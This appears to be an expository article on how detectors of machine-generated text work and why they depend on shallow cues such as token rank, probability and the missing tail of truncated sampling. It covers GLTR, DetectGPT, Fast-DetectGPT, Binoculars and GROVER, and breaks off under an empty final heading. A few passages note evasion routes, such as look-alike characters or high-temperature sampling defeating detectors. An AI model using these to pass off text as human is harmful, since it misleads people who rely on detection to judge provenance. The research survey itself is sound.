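# Shallow statistical cues learned by detectors of machine-generated text

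## How text is sampled from a model and how detectors are trained

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that labels a passage as human-written or machine-generated, or gives it a score that a user can turn into such a label. Many detectors do very well on the tests in their own papers. Much of that success comes from simple statistics, such as how often rare words appear or where the lines break, and it can disappear when the text comes from a different model, or from the same model with one setting changed. The reasons lie in how a language model produces text and how researchers train a detector on it.

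### From probabilities to text

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in most of the early research on detection, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The probability of a whole passage under the model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. For a passage of a few hundred tokens, this product is inconveniently small, so researchers often use the average log probability per token instead.

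To turn a model's probabilities into text, a program picks one token, appends it, runs the model again and repeats. The rule for picking is called the decoding strategy. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the model gives the probabilities in the first column below. The numbers are invented, and a real model's table would have tens of thousands of rows. The other columns show the probabilities after three common adjustments, rounded to three decimal places.

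| Next token | Untruncated | Temperature 0.7 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 0.500 | 0.637 | 0.714 | 0.538 |
| bed | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| floor | 0.150 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.161 |
| roof | 0.080 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.086 |
| piano | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| treaty | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

Untruncated sampling draws from the first column as it stands, so the cat sleeps on the treaty one time in fifty.

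Temperature changes every probability in the column. In the notation of Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are scaled by the same factor so that they sum to 1. With T = 0.7 the exponent is about 1.43, so 0.50 becomes 0.371 and 0.02 becomes 0.004. The six results sum to 0.583, and dividing each by that sum gives the second column. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. As T approaches 0, the chance that the program picks the most probable token approaches 1, but at any temperature above 0 it can still pick "treaty".

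Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. With k = 2, "sofa" and "bed" total 0.70, so "sofa" gets 0.50/0.70, or 0.714. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. Here the first three tokens total only 0.85, so "roof" is included too, and the program divides by the new total of 0.93. Some papers, such as *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019), instead describe a set whose total is no greater than p, which would stop at three tokens here. Taken literally, that version would leave no tokens to draw from whenever the most probable token exceeded p, so the original definition is safer.

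Holtzman and colleagues argue for truncation because of what they call the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable at a given step but together hold a noticeable share of the probability. When they sampled GPT-2 Large without truncation, the text drifted into nonsense. When they searched for highly probable continuations instead, the output got stuck in loops, in one case repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. Top-k sampling is a compromise, but it uses the same k at every step. A small k makes the text bland when hundreds of next words are reasonable. If only one or two are, a large k lets in bad candidates, and rescaling then raises their probability. The nucleus grows and shrinks with the distribution, in their account from one token to about a thousand.

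All of these choices affect the text in ways that a program can count. If every step of a 200-token passage had the probabilities in the table, untruncated sampling would produce about 14 tokens from the bottom two rows, and sampling at temperature 0.7 would produce about 6. Top-k and nucleus sampling would produce none.

### The models and data of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages, out of concern that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. The version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) came out in February, followed by the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Other papers list the same smallest model as 117 million. With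 the May release, OpenAI published a dataset for studying detection. For each of the four sizes, it has 250,000 training samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation and another 250,000 drawn with top-k at k = 40, plus 5,000 each for validation and testing. It also has 250,000 human documents from WebText, the collection of web pages used to train GPT-2, taken from a part that OpenAI had held back from training. Two other projects from the same months appear throughout the literature. GROVER generates news articles and also works as a detector (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*), and GLTR colours each word by how highly a language model ranks it (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019, *GLTR*).

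### Building a detector

Researchers usually train detectors on equal amounts of human-written and machine-generated text. For each decoding strategy they studied, Ippolito and colleagues used 250,000 passages from GPT-2 Large and 250,000 passages of web text, with a further 5,000 pairs for validation and testing. They excluded passages shorter than 192 tokens. They deliberately took the human text from the same source as GPT-2's training data. If they had used novels, for example, a classifier could have scored well by distinguishing novels from web pages. Training sets can also be much smaller. Zellers and colleagues used 5,000 articles of each kind because they reasoned that a defender would rarely have many samples from one adversary.

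The next step is to fit a classifier, a program that outputs a number for each passage. Training adjusts its parameters until the number tends to be high for the machine pile and low for the human one. The strongest classifier in the study by Ippolito and colleagues was BERT, a language model that takes in the words on both sides of each position, further trained on this task. A much simpler one used a bag of words, which represents a passage by how many times each of the 50,000 tokens occurs in it and ignores their order. This classifier multiplies each count by a weight and uses the sum to classify the passage. Nobody tells either classifier which differences matter. Using any feature that separates the two piles reduces the error, whether or not a person would regard that feature as a sign of machine writing.

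A zero-shot detector computes a score from a language model's probabilities and compares it with a threshold, without training a classifier. Solaiman and colleagues proposed the simplest version, in which the score is the total probability of the passage. When Ippolito and colleagues tried this method, they still needed labelled examples, but only to set the threshold. They classified a passage as machine-generated if its likelihood was closer to the average for machine texts than to the average for human ones.

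Researchers still divide detectors into zero-shot and supervised ones. *SPADE* (2026) lists Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which both use language-model probabilities, among its zero-shot baselines, and a further-trained RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) among its supervised ones. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese text, attributes the zero-shot results to probability and token-ranking signals that carry across kinds of text, while the signals a supervised detector uses depend on its architecture and training texts.

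### Accuracy and AUC

*C-ReD* (2026) defines accuracy as the share of texts that a detector classifies correctly at a fixed threshold. Most test sets in this field are balanced, with as many human texts as machine texts. On a balanced set, 50% counts as chance because a program can score that by guessing at random or by always answering "human". If the set had nine human texts for every machine text, always answering "human" would score 90%.

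A detector with high accuracy can still be wrong about most of the texts it flags. In November 2019 OpenAI released a detector that caught about 95% of the text from the largest GPT-2, and said it was not accurate enough to be used on its own. If 100 of 10,000 texts come from a machine, and a detector is right 95% of the time on both human and machine text, it will catch 95 of the 100 machine texts and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones.

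AUC (AUROC in many papers) does not depend on a threshold. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes it as the probability that a detector ranks a machine text above a human one. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in eight of the nine machine-human pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Accuracy on the same scores changes with the threshold, from 4 out of 6 at 0.5 to 5 out of 6 at 0.35.

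AUC and accuracy can differ considerably on real data. On top-k text that began with a single human-written token, the BERT detector of Ippolito and colleagues had an AUC of 0.99 but an accuracy of only 88%. It ranked the texts almost perfectly, but its threshold for classifying them was in the wrong place. Which text is harder to detect can also depend on the measure. Accuracy was slightly higher on nucleus samples than on untruncated ones (81% against 79%), but AUC was lower (0.89 against 0.92).

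An AUC of 0.5 means that a detector ranks pairs of human and machine texts no better than chance. An AUC near 0 means that its score separates the two groups very well but in the wrong direction, so it gets almost every pair wrong. Dubois and colleagues found this with Binoculars, which treats unusually predictable text as machine-made. On text from a small Llama model, its AUC was 0.993 at temperature 0.5 but 0.002 at temperature 1.3, where the text was more surprising than human writing and was therefore scored as more human. Flipping the sign of the score would correct the second result but make the first almost entirely wrong. A user who doesn't know the temperature can't tell how to interpret a single score, although a second threshold for suspiciously surprising texts might help.

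### Shallow cues and quality

A shallow cue is a feature that a program can compute from token counts, ranks, probabilities or formatting, without judging meaning, truth or coherence. One example is the share of tokens that come from the bottom rows of the table above. An even simpler one is whether the text contains a double space. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) reports that this check gives the right label 99% of the time on one widely used set of scientific abstracts.

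Readers who call a text good usually mean that it is coherent and true, and that it answers the question or stays on the subject. The quantities in the definition measure none of these things. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, writing that they aimed to understand the "statistical signature" of text and not its content.

A shallow cue can be good evidence. The double space is bad evidence because it is an artifact of how the texts were collected. The human abstracts had kept the line wrapping of their source files, while most of the machine-generated ones arrived as a single block. But in two other collections of abstracts, Voznyuk and Grabovoy found a gap in average word length that no reformatting removes, and they treat it as a real difference in style between people and models. That makes it legitimate evidence of who wrote an abstract, though not of whether the abstract's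 findings are correct.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well a detector could judge whether text was true and whether a machine wrote it. They used GROVER to answer questions about news articles, marked each answer true or false by hand, and trained GROVER's detector to tell the false answers from the true ones. It reached 71% accuracy, where always guessing the more common label would have given 51%. Part of that margin came from length, because false answers tended to be longer, and accuracy fell to 62% on answers of up to ten words. When human answers replaced the true machine ones, so that the task became telling machine from human, accuracy rose to 83%.

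In a second experiment, they deleted one "not" or "no" from a New York Times article and inserted another elsewhere, which usually reverses the meaning of two statements and barely changes the style. The detector scored 53%. These results are for one detector from 2019, and judging by the 71%, falsehood does seem to leave a faint trace in the wording. Still, a detector that is good at identifying machine-generated text was close to useless at identifying false statements when the style stayed the same.

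The distinction matters in adversarial training, where a developer trains a text generator with such a classifier's score as the reward. The classifier is then called a discriminator. The generator learns whatever raises the score, so if the score depends on rare words or line breaks, the generator learns to change how it uses them.

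## Token rank and probability as a cue

A language model can compute the probability of each token in an existing text, given the tokens before it. Top-k sampling, low temperatures and searches for highly probable text all favour the tokens that the model ranks highest, so a passage made almost entirely of such tokens is suspicious. Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR on this idea, assuming that most text generators would use one of these methods because fluent output seemed to require it.

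### GLTR's three tests

GLTR computes three numbers at each position. In the formulas below, p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v at that position, given the preceding text, and x is the token that appears there.

- Probability: p(x)
- Rank: 1 + the number of tokens v for which p(v) > p(x)
- Entropy: −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over the whole vocabulary

With the invented probabilities from the earlier table, the last word of "The cat slept on the roof" has a probability of 0.08 and a rank of 4, behind "sofa", "bed" and "floor". The entropy at that position, using natural logarithms, is 1.38. A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability, and entropy is the expected surprise at a position, so it doesn't depend on which word actually comes next.

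The weakest of Gehrmann and colleagues' three ideas was that machine text would have low entropy, because a model should predict confidently after a context that resembles its own output. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that machine text more often had higher entropy than human text. Even when they treated high entropy as the sign of machine text, the test's average AUC was only 0.57 on both news and Wikipedia text. On stories it was 0.38, which means that machine text there tended to have lower entropy, as Gehrmann and colleagues had expected.

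The rank test is the one GLTR users see. The tool colours a word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple beyond that. The example sentence below uses invented ranks, counts each word as one token and leaves out the opening "The".

| Word | Rank | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| old | 35 | yellow |
| sailor | 640 | red |
| mended | 2,300 | purple |
| his | 2 | green |
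| concertina | 8,900 | purple |
| before | 14 | yellow |
| breakfast | 9 | green |

Two of the seven words are green, two yellow, one red and two purple. A classifier receives only those four shares, not the words themselves. A program limited to the top 40 tokens could not have produced this sentence. It might have produced "The old man closed his eyes and slept", with ranks such as 35, 1, 28, 1, 1, 2 and 31. Four of those words would be green and three yellow.

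The public version of GLTR ranked words with the smallest GPT-2 or with BERT. In one demonstration, Gehrmann and colleagues gave it a passage generated by the largest GPT-2. No tokens were purple and very few were red, while a New York Times article and a scientific abstract had many more of both.

### The evidence for GLTR

To test the cue more formally, Gehrmann and colleagues collected 50 articles from each of six sources. The machine sources were the largest GPT-2 model at temperature 0.7, the same model with top-k sampling at k = 40, and Heliograf, the Washington Post's system for reporting on local sports and elections. The human sources were children's books, the New York Times, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. They trained simple classifiers on two human and two machine sources at a time and tested them on the remaining two.

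With GPT-2 as the scoring model, the four rank buckets gave an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for the average probability of the words. BERT's ranks did almost as well, at 0.85. A bag-of-words model scored only 0.63, but it was at a disadvantage because it had to learn weights for thousands of words from 200 articles and then apply them to unseen sources. A word outside the top 100 predictions was evidence of a human author (odds ratio for human authorship 5.32), while a word that was the model's top prediction was evidence of a machine (odds ratio 0.09).

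Gehrmann and colleagues also tested the colours with 35 students in a university course on language processing. The students judged five texts without the colours, had a short tutorial, and then judged five more with them. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Without the colours, the students did worse than the 60% they would have scored by always answering "machine", since three of every five texts were machine-generated. The coloured round always came second, so some of the gain may be due to practice.

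### A failed replication

Ippolito and colleagues trained a four-bucket classifier on their much larger set of GPT-2 passages, and it barely beat chance, with an AUC of 0.52 on top-k text, 0.56 on nucleus samples and 0.55 on untruncated samples. The bag-of-words classifier, which had done much worse than the four-bucket one in the GLTR experiment, reached 0.87 on the top-k text.

Their explanation is that their human text matched GPT-2's training data, while much of GLTR's human text came from children's books and scientific abstracts. A model trained on web pages is likely to give low ranks to the vocabulary of a *Nature* abstract, whether a person or a machine wrote it. If so, part of GLTR's 0.87 score came from the difference between its human sources and GPT-2's training data. Testing on unseen sources would not remove this effect, because the unseen human source was often just as unlike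 a typical web page.

This criticism of the 0.87 is fair, but it can't easily explain a figure as low as 0.52. Ippolito and colleagues ranked the tokens with the same model that had generated the text. A token drawn from the top 40 can't rank outside the top 100, so the last bucket should have been empty for every top-k passage. If just 3% of human tokens ranked outside the top 100, independently of one another, only about 0.3% of 192-token human passages would contain none. That bucket alone should then separate the two groups almost perfectly.

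They also tried 50 equal bins of 1,000 ranks each and got an AUC of 0.76 on the same top-k passages, which makes the 0.52 even stranger. Top-k text falls entirely in the first bin, so the evidence has to come from human tokens that rank outside the top 1,000, and therefore also outside the top 100. The 0.52 seems more likely to come from a problem in fitting the four-bucket classifier, or a mismatch between the generated tokens and the scored ones, than from a missing cue, though this is a guess. The 0.87 is probably too high and the 0.52 too low.

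The two papers describe GLTR's rank buckets differently. Gehrmann and colleagues say that their classifier used the tool's colours, with boundaries at 10, 100 and 1,000. Ippolito and colleagues list the buckets as rank 1, ranks 2 to 5, ranks 6 to 100, and everything beyond. Gehrmann and colleagues also give an odds ratio for the top prediction, which fits the second description better because none of the colours isolates rank 1. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (Sasse, Sarioglu Kayi and colleagues, 2024) used the boundaries at 10, 100 and 1,000.

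### Why the sign of the probability cue reverses

OpenAI tested its total-probability threshold on GPT-2 text. In a note in OpenAI's code repository, Clark, Radford and Wu report that the largest GPT-2 could identify its own top-k text 81.8% of the time. Solaiman and colleagues give 83% to 85% for the same baseline in OpenAI's report and don't explain the difference. The human documents came from WebText, so the cue worked even when the human text matched GPT-2's training data. Ippolito and colleagues got only 61% from a similar threshold on their 192-token top-k passages.

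Clark and colleagues also noticed that the direction of the cue depended on the sampling method. Untruncated samples had lower probability than human text, while top-k samples had higher probability.

Top-k sampling cuts off the tail of the distribution, which makes the text more probable on average than what people write, even when the model's probabilities are perfect. In the cat example, untruncated sampling gives an average log probability of −1.38 per token. Human text would have the same average if people continued the sentence in exactly the proportions that the model predicts. Top-k sampling with k = 2 allows only "sofa" and "bed", which raises the average to −0.95.

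The same arithmetic predicts a tie for untruncated sampling. The tie breaks because models learn to predict the next token of human text but have to continue their own text during generation, a mismatch known as exposure bias. If the program draws "treaty", the model has to continue "The cat slept on the treaty", for which its training offers little guidance. Its probabilities spread out, so the next draw is likely to be odd too. The oddities build up, which Holtzman and colleagues describe as the model "confusing itself".

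*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* found in 2019 that the entropy of generated text rose sharply with length. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, found the same pattern in models with up to about 70 billion parameters. The average surprisal of human text under these models stayed level or fell slightly over a passage, while the entropy of their own output rose. This gap was hardly smaller in larger models on Wikipedia articles and stories. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues use as an illustration, cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

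A single threshold can't handle both cases. The averages below are from Dubois and colleagues, who generated text with a Llama model of about 3 billion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the average surprise per token, so higher values mean less predictable text.

| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.10 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 4.98 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10.41 |
| Human | 14.32 |
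| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 19.07 |
| Untruncated | 38.08 |

A rule that flags everything below 8 would catch the first two rows but miss the untruncated text, and a rule that flags everything above 25 would do the opposite. Using both rules would catch all three but miss the two nucleus settings, which fall on either side of the human average. Individual texts vary widely around these averages, so the real errors would be worse.

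Whether machine text is more or less likely than human text depends on more than the sampling method. Mitchell and colleagues prompted models with the first 30 tokens of news articles and reported sampling at temperature 1 without truncation. The generated text was more likely than the human text, contrary to the account above, and a threshold on log probability had an AUC of 0.86 for GPT-2. The human prompt may have kept the generated text from drifting, and the real news articles may have resembled the models' training data less closely than WebText resembled GPT-2's.

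Cao and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions lowers its entropy, and in the largest models pushes it below the level that would match human text. Sasse and colleagues compared the base model LLaMA with its chat-trained version, Vicuna, measuring how well log probability separated human from machine text on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). Averaged over several sampling settings, the separation was 0.467 for LLaMA and 0.855 for Vicuna. The assumption that human text is more surprising is therefore safer for a chatbot at ordinary settings than for a base model sampled without truncation.

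### Measuring surprise against a baseline

Raw probability is also an unreliable cue because it depends on a text's subject. A language model assigns low probability to a text about an unusual subject, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Later zero-shot detectors account for this by comparing each passage's probability with a baseline specific to that passage.

DetectGPT compares the passage with light rewrites of it. A program hides random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone, and a separate model called T5 fills the gaps. After 100 such rewrites, the program computes

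d = log p(passage) − average of log p(rewrite)

and divides by the standard deviation of the rewrites' log probabilities. Suppose a passage has a log probability of −300 and its rewrites average −318 with a standard deviation of 6. The score is 18/6, or 3, which points to a machine. A human passage might have a log probability of −340 and rewrites that average −341, for a score of about 0.17.

Mitchell and colleagues interpret d as a measure of curvature. Machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the model's log probability, so almost any small change makes it less likely, while changes to human text can move the probability either way. On news articles from five models, DetectGPT had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for the best simple threshold, which used the logarithm of the rank. On stories the gain was negligible, 0.97 compared with 0.96. The method works best with probabilities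 from the model that generated the text, which a user often doesn't have. It also has to score about a hundred rewrites of every passage.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of that cost. Their method leaves the passage as it is and asks, at each position, which other tokens the model might have produced there. The score is

(log p(passage) − μ) / σ

where μ is the log probability to expect if every token were a random draw from the model's prediction at that position, and σ is the standard deviation. In the cat example the expected value is −1.38. "Sofa", at −0.69, is 0.69 above it, and "treaty", at −3.91, is 2.53 below. In one comparison the whole job took 233 seconds, against about 22 hours for DetectGPT.

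When one model does all the scoring, −μ is the entropy from GLTR's third test, summed over the passage. On text from five models, entropy alone had an average AUC of 0.50 and log probability alone had 0.87. Fast-DetectGPT, which adds the two and divides by σ, reached 0.99. Entropy does not indicate authorship by itself, but it is a good measure of how surprising a token should be at each position.

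The formula also misses machine text sampled from the scoring model's full distribution. In such text, the tokens above and below expectation cancel out on average, so the score should be near 0. Bao and colleagues report that human text also scores near 0, while their machine text scored around 3. Their machine passages must therefore have been more predictable than samples from the scoring model's full distribution.

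Binoculars, from Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts, and it uses two related models. Call their predictions q and r. The numerator is the log-perplexity of the passage under q, which is the average surprise of its actual tokens. The denominator, called the log cross-perplexity, is the average surprise under q of the tokens that r predicts at the same positions:

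B = average of [−log q(x)] / average of [−Σ r(v) log q(v)]

Binoculars labels a passage as machine-generated when its score is low, which means that the actual tokens were more predictable than a language model's choices would usually be in that context. In the standard version, q is Falcon-7B-Instruct and r is its base model, Falcon-7B.

Binoculars solves what Hans and colleagues call the "capybara problem". They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the request as context, the answer has a very high perplexity, well above the average for both human and machine writing, so a plain perplexity threshold would label it human. But any continuation of a story about an astrophysicist capybara is surprising, so the denominator of the Binoculars ratio is high as well. The ratio was 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly labelled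 the text as machine-generated. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of human texts, it detected over 90% of the news articles, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT.

DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars all correct for the subject and the context, but they still assume that human wording is more surprising than machine wording in context. Hans and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. Because of it, sampling at a high temperature can reverse Binoculars' score.

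### Zero-shot detectors in 2026

La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, still treat Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT as the detectors to beat. Their method shuffles a passage's sentences and measures how much its perplexity changes. They expect shuffling to disrupt machine text more than human text, so the method doesn't require machine text to be more predictable to begin with. They call the method zero-shot, but it relies on curves fitted to human and machine examples from each kind of text.

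The table gives average error rates on two benchmarks. RAID covers eight kinds of English text and 11 text generators. MULTITuDE contains news in 18 languages, and La Cava and Tagarelli compared only three detectors on it. For GLTR and log probability, they trained a simple classifier on the scores.

| Detector | Human texts flagged, RAID | Machine texts missed, RAID | Machine texts missed, MULTITuDE |
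|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability | 4.8% | 5.0% | – |
| GLTR | 5.4% | 5.1% | – |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 1.7% | 4.4% | 58.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% | 82.3% |
| Luminol-AIDetect | 0.1% | 3.1% | 8.7% |

On RAID, the token rank and probability cues proposed in 2019 still detect machine-generated text well when a classifier sets the threshold. But RAID dates from 2024, so its machine texts come from models that are now old, and these results may not carry over to current ones.

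The scores are also easy to disrupt. La Cava and Tagarelli tested Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on a version of RAID in which look-alike characters replace ordinary letters, and each detector missed 97.9% of the machine texts. A reader would hardly notice the change, but it alters the tokens and therefore every probability.

Language causes a similar failure. Binoculars missed 0.3% of the machine-generated news in English but labelled all of it in Arabic and Russian as human, while wrongly flagging almost no human text in any language. La Cava and Tagarelli blame tokenization, which breaks such text into small fragments and makes the probability estimates less stable. The threshold may also be wrong for those languages. Error rates at a fixed threshold can't show whether Binoculars still ranks the machine texts correctly against the human ones.

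## The missing tail left by truncated sampling

Nucleus sampling at p = 0.96 never picks the least likely tokens, which make up the last few percent of the model's probability. People use such tokens every sentence or two. For a detector that can tell where the cut falls, their absence is a strong cue, and it gets stronger as the text gets longer. Zellers and colleagues used this to explain their odd 2019 finding that GROVER was the best detector they could find for its own fake news.

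### GROVER as generator and detector

GROVER generates text with a left-to-right language model that has the same architecture as GPT-2 and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Each training article came with its website, date, authors and headline, and the model learned to produce any of these fields from the others. A user can therefore supply a newspaper's name, a date and a headline, and get a matching article. The three sizes are Base (124 million parameters), Large (355 million) and Mega (1.5 billion).

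To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues put a special marker at the end of each article. GROVER's internal state at the marker reflects the whole article, and one added layer turns that state into a label, human or machine. They trained this version on labelled articles. They built the detector from a version of the model saved after 700,000 training steps, while the generator had 800,000, so that it would not start as an exact copy of the generator, though the two are still very similar.

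For the main experiment, GROVER wrote new bodies for 10,000 articles published in April 2019, after its training data ended. Another 10,000 real articles from that month were the human text. Zellers and colleagues trained the detectors on 5,000 articles of each kind and tested them on another 8,000 in total. They compared GROVER as a detector with GPT-2, BERT and FastText, a small classifier that uses counts of words and short phrases. For each pair of generator and detector, they tried six values of p from 0.9 to 1 and reported the test accuracy at the value that was hardest for the detector in validation. The table gives these accuracies for most of the detectors, and chance accuracy is 50%.

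| Detector | Parameters | Text by GROVER-Mega | Text by GROVER-Large | Text by GROVER-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER-Mega | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| GROVER-Large | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| GROVER-Base | 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% | 88.0% |
| BERT-Large | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% | 93.7% |
| FastText | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% | 70.0% |

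Detection accuracy depends heavily on model size. A GROVER detector gets 90% or slightly more on text from a generator of its own size, over 98% on text from a smaller one and under 80% on text from a larger one. Comparing GROVER-Mega's 91.6% with BERT-Large's 68.0% is therefore somewhat unfair, because GROVER-Mega has more than four times as many parameters. GROVER-Large, which is about the same size as BERT-Large, scored 79.5%, so roughly half of the gap comes from size.

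Detectors were more accurate when the task was to pick the machine-written article from a pair with the same headline and other details. GROVER-Mega's accuracy was then 98.8% and BERT-Large's was 75.3%. Zellers and colleagues suggest that the detectors' scores for single articles were poorly calibrated.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* also tested detection when a defender has little text from the generator in question. With only a few examples from GROVER-Mega, accuracy stayed around 50%. After adding articles from GROVER-Large to the training set, between 16 and 256 examples from GROVER-Mega were enough to reach about 78%. A larger supply of examples raised accuracy from 92% to as much as 98%. A GROVER detector trained only on GROVER's articles also recognised 96% of the news written by the largest GPT-2.

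### How often human text stays inside the nucleus

At every position, a nucleus with p = 0.96 holds about 96% of the model's probability. Suppose that people choose each next word exactly as often as the model predicts. Each human token then falls inside the nucleus 96% of the time, and a human text of n tokens stays inside throughout with probability

pⁿ

The chance that a human text of 192 tokens, the length that Ippolito and colleagues used in 2019, stays inside the nucleus throughout is 0.96¹⁹², or about one in 2,500. For 1,024 tokens, the length of the longest articles in the GROVER experiment, it is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹. Text produced by nucleus sampling always stays inside. A program that knew the model, the prompt and p could therefore flag every 192-token text that never leaves the nucleus. It would catch all of the machine texts and wrongly flag about 0.04% of the human ones.

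To check a token, such a program would add up the probabilities of the tokens the model ranks above it. In the earlier example about the cat, the probabilities of the tokens ranked above "roof" total 0.85, so "roof" is inside a nucleus with p = 0.9. The total for "piano" is 0.93, so it is outside.

GLTR's rank buckets can't be used for this test, because the nucleus cutoff falls at a different rank at each step. If the model gives its top word a probability of 0.97, the second word is outside the nucleus. When the probability is spread over many words, even the 500th can be inside. This may partly explain why rank-based classifiers barely beat chance on the nucleus samples of Ippolito and colleagues, even with ranks from the model that generated the text.

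Trained detectors also fall well short of the theoretical figure. BERT reached 81% on the same 192-token samples, where the calculation would allow more than 99.9%. GROVER-Mega reached 91.6%, but on articles up to five times as long. These detectors learn from labelled examples which differences matter, without being programmed to add up probabilities. The calculation shows how much evidence truncation leaves in a text, and a detector may use only a little of it.

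### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes the nucleus holds exactly p, but it usually holds somewhat more. In the cat example, the nucleus for p = 0.9 holds 0.93. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often human text contains tokens that nucleus sampling could not have produced. They ran 5,261 human texts from books, news and Wikipedia through five open models, from GPT-2 to an 11-billion-parameter Falcon. The last column below repeats the calculation with their measured rates in place of 1 − p.

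| p | Chance that 192 human tokens all stay inside, by the formula | Human tokens outside, measured | Chance recalculated from the measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 in 610 million | 8.0% | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.95 | 1 in 19,000 | 3.9% | 1 in 2,100 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 7 | 0.8% | 1 in 5 |

At p = 0.95 the correction makes little practical difference. At p = 0.99 the cue is weak in a text of this length with or without the correction, but at 1,024 tokens the recalculated chance falls to about 1 in 3,700.

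The formula also relies on the model being calibrated, meaning that human tokens fall outside the nucleus as often as the model's own probabilities imply. On average this seems to be nearly true. In a second analysis of the same five models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that a nucleus with p = 0.9 left out 8% of the probability and 8.8% of the human tokens. They warn that agreement on average doesn't prove that the models are calibrated. The books and Wikipedia articles were probably in the models' training data, and if so, human tokens in unseen text would fall outside the nucleus more often.

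Multiplying 0.96 by itself 192 times also treats each token as an independent draw. This would be harmless for a model that was exactly calibrated in every context, because the chance of leaving the nucleus would be about 4% at each step whatever had come before. But real models are at best calibrated on average, and some kinds of writing leave the nucleus far more often than others. In a smaller test with three GPT-2 models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k sampling at k = 10 could not produce 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, compared with 12.0% in function words, such as "the" and "of". A report full of names will therefore leave the nucleus more often than plain dialogue.

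To illustrate such differences, suppose that half of all human texts leave the nucleus at 1% of their tokens and the other half at 7%. The average is still 4%, but about 7% of all 192-token texts would never leave it, compared with 0.04% under independence. These rates are invented, but they suggest that a perfect tail detector's false-alarm rate would be much higher than pⁿ, and that it would wrongly flag the plainest human writing most often.

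Finally, the detector has to locate the generator's cut. The edge of the nucleus depends on the generator's probabilities, which depend on the prompt. A different model puts the edge elsewhere, so some tokens that the generator could choose seem to come from the tail, and the gap is no longer empty. Zellers and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for BERT's poor results. Top-k sampling is easier to detect because a cut at a fixed rank also removes rare words from the text as a whole, which a detector can measure without access to the generator.

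If detectors rely on the missing tail, text from sampling methods that keep more of the tail should be harder to detect. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with rules that keep every token above a small minimum probability. Their detectors used only two numbers, a text's average log probability under an unrelated model and a measure of how rarely it repeats phrases. For text from Qwen2-7B, AUC fell as the rules excluded fewer human tokens, as predicted, and the most permissive rule reduced it by 0.14 to 0.16 compared with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. For GPT-2 XL, the same rule cut the share of excluded human tokens from 9.2% to 6.1%, but AUC rose by 0.011 with one type of classifier and fell by 0.105 with another.

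This test is only indirect, because two averages can't directly show that the tail is empty. The mixed result for GPT-2 XL might also arise because a weaker model is more likely to lose coherence when it draws more often from its tail.

### The opposite cue in untruncated text

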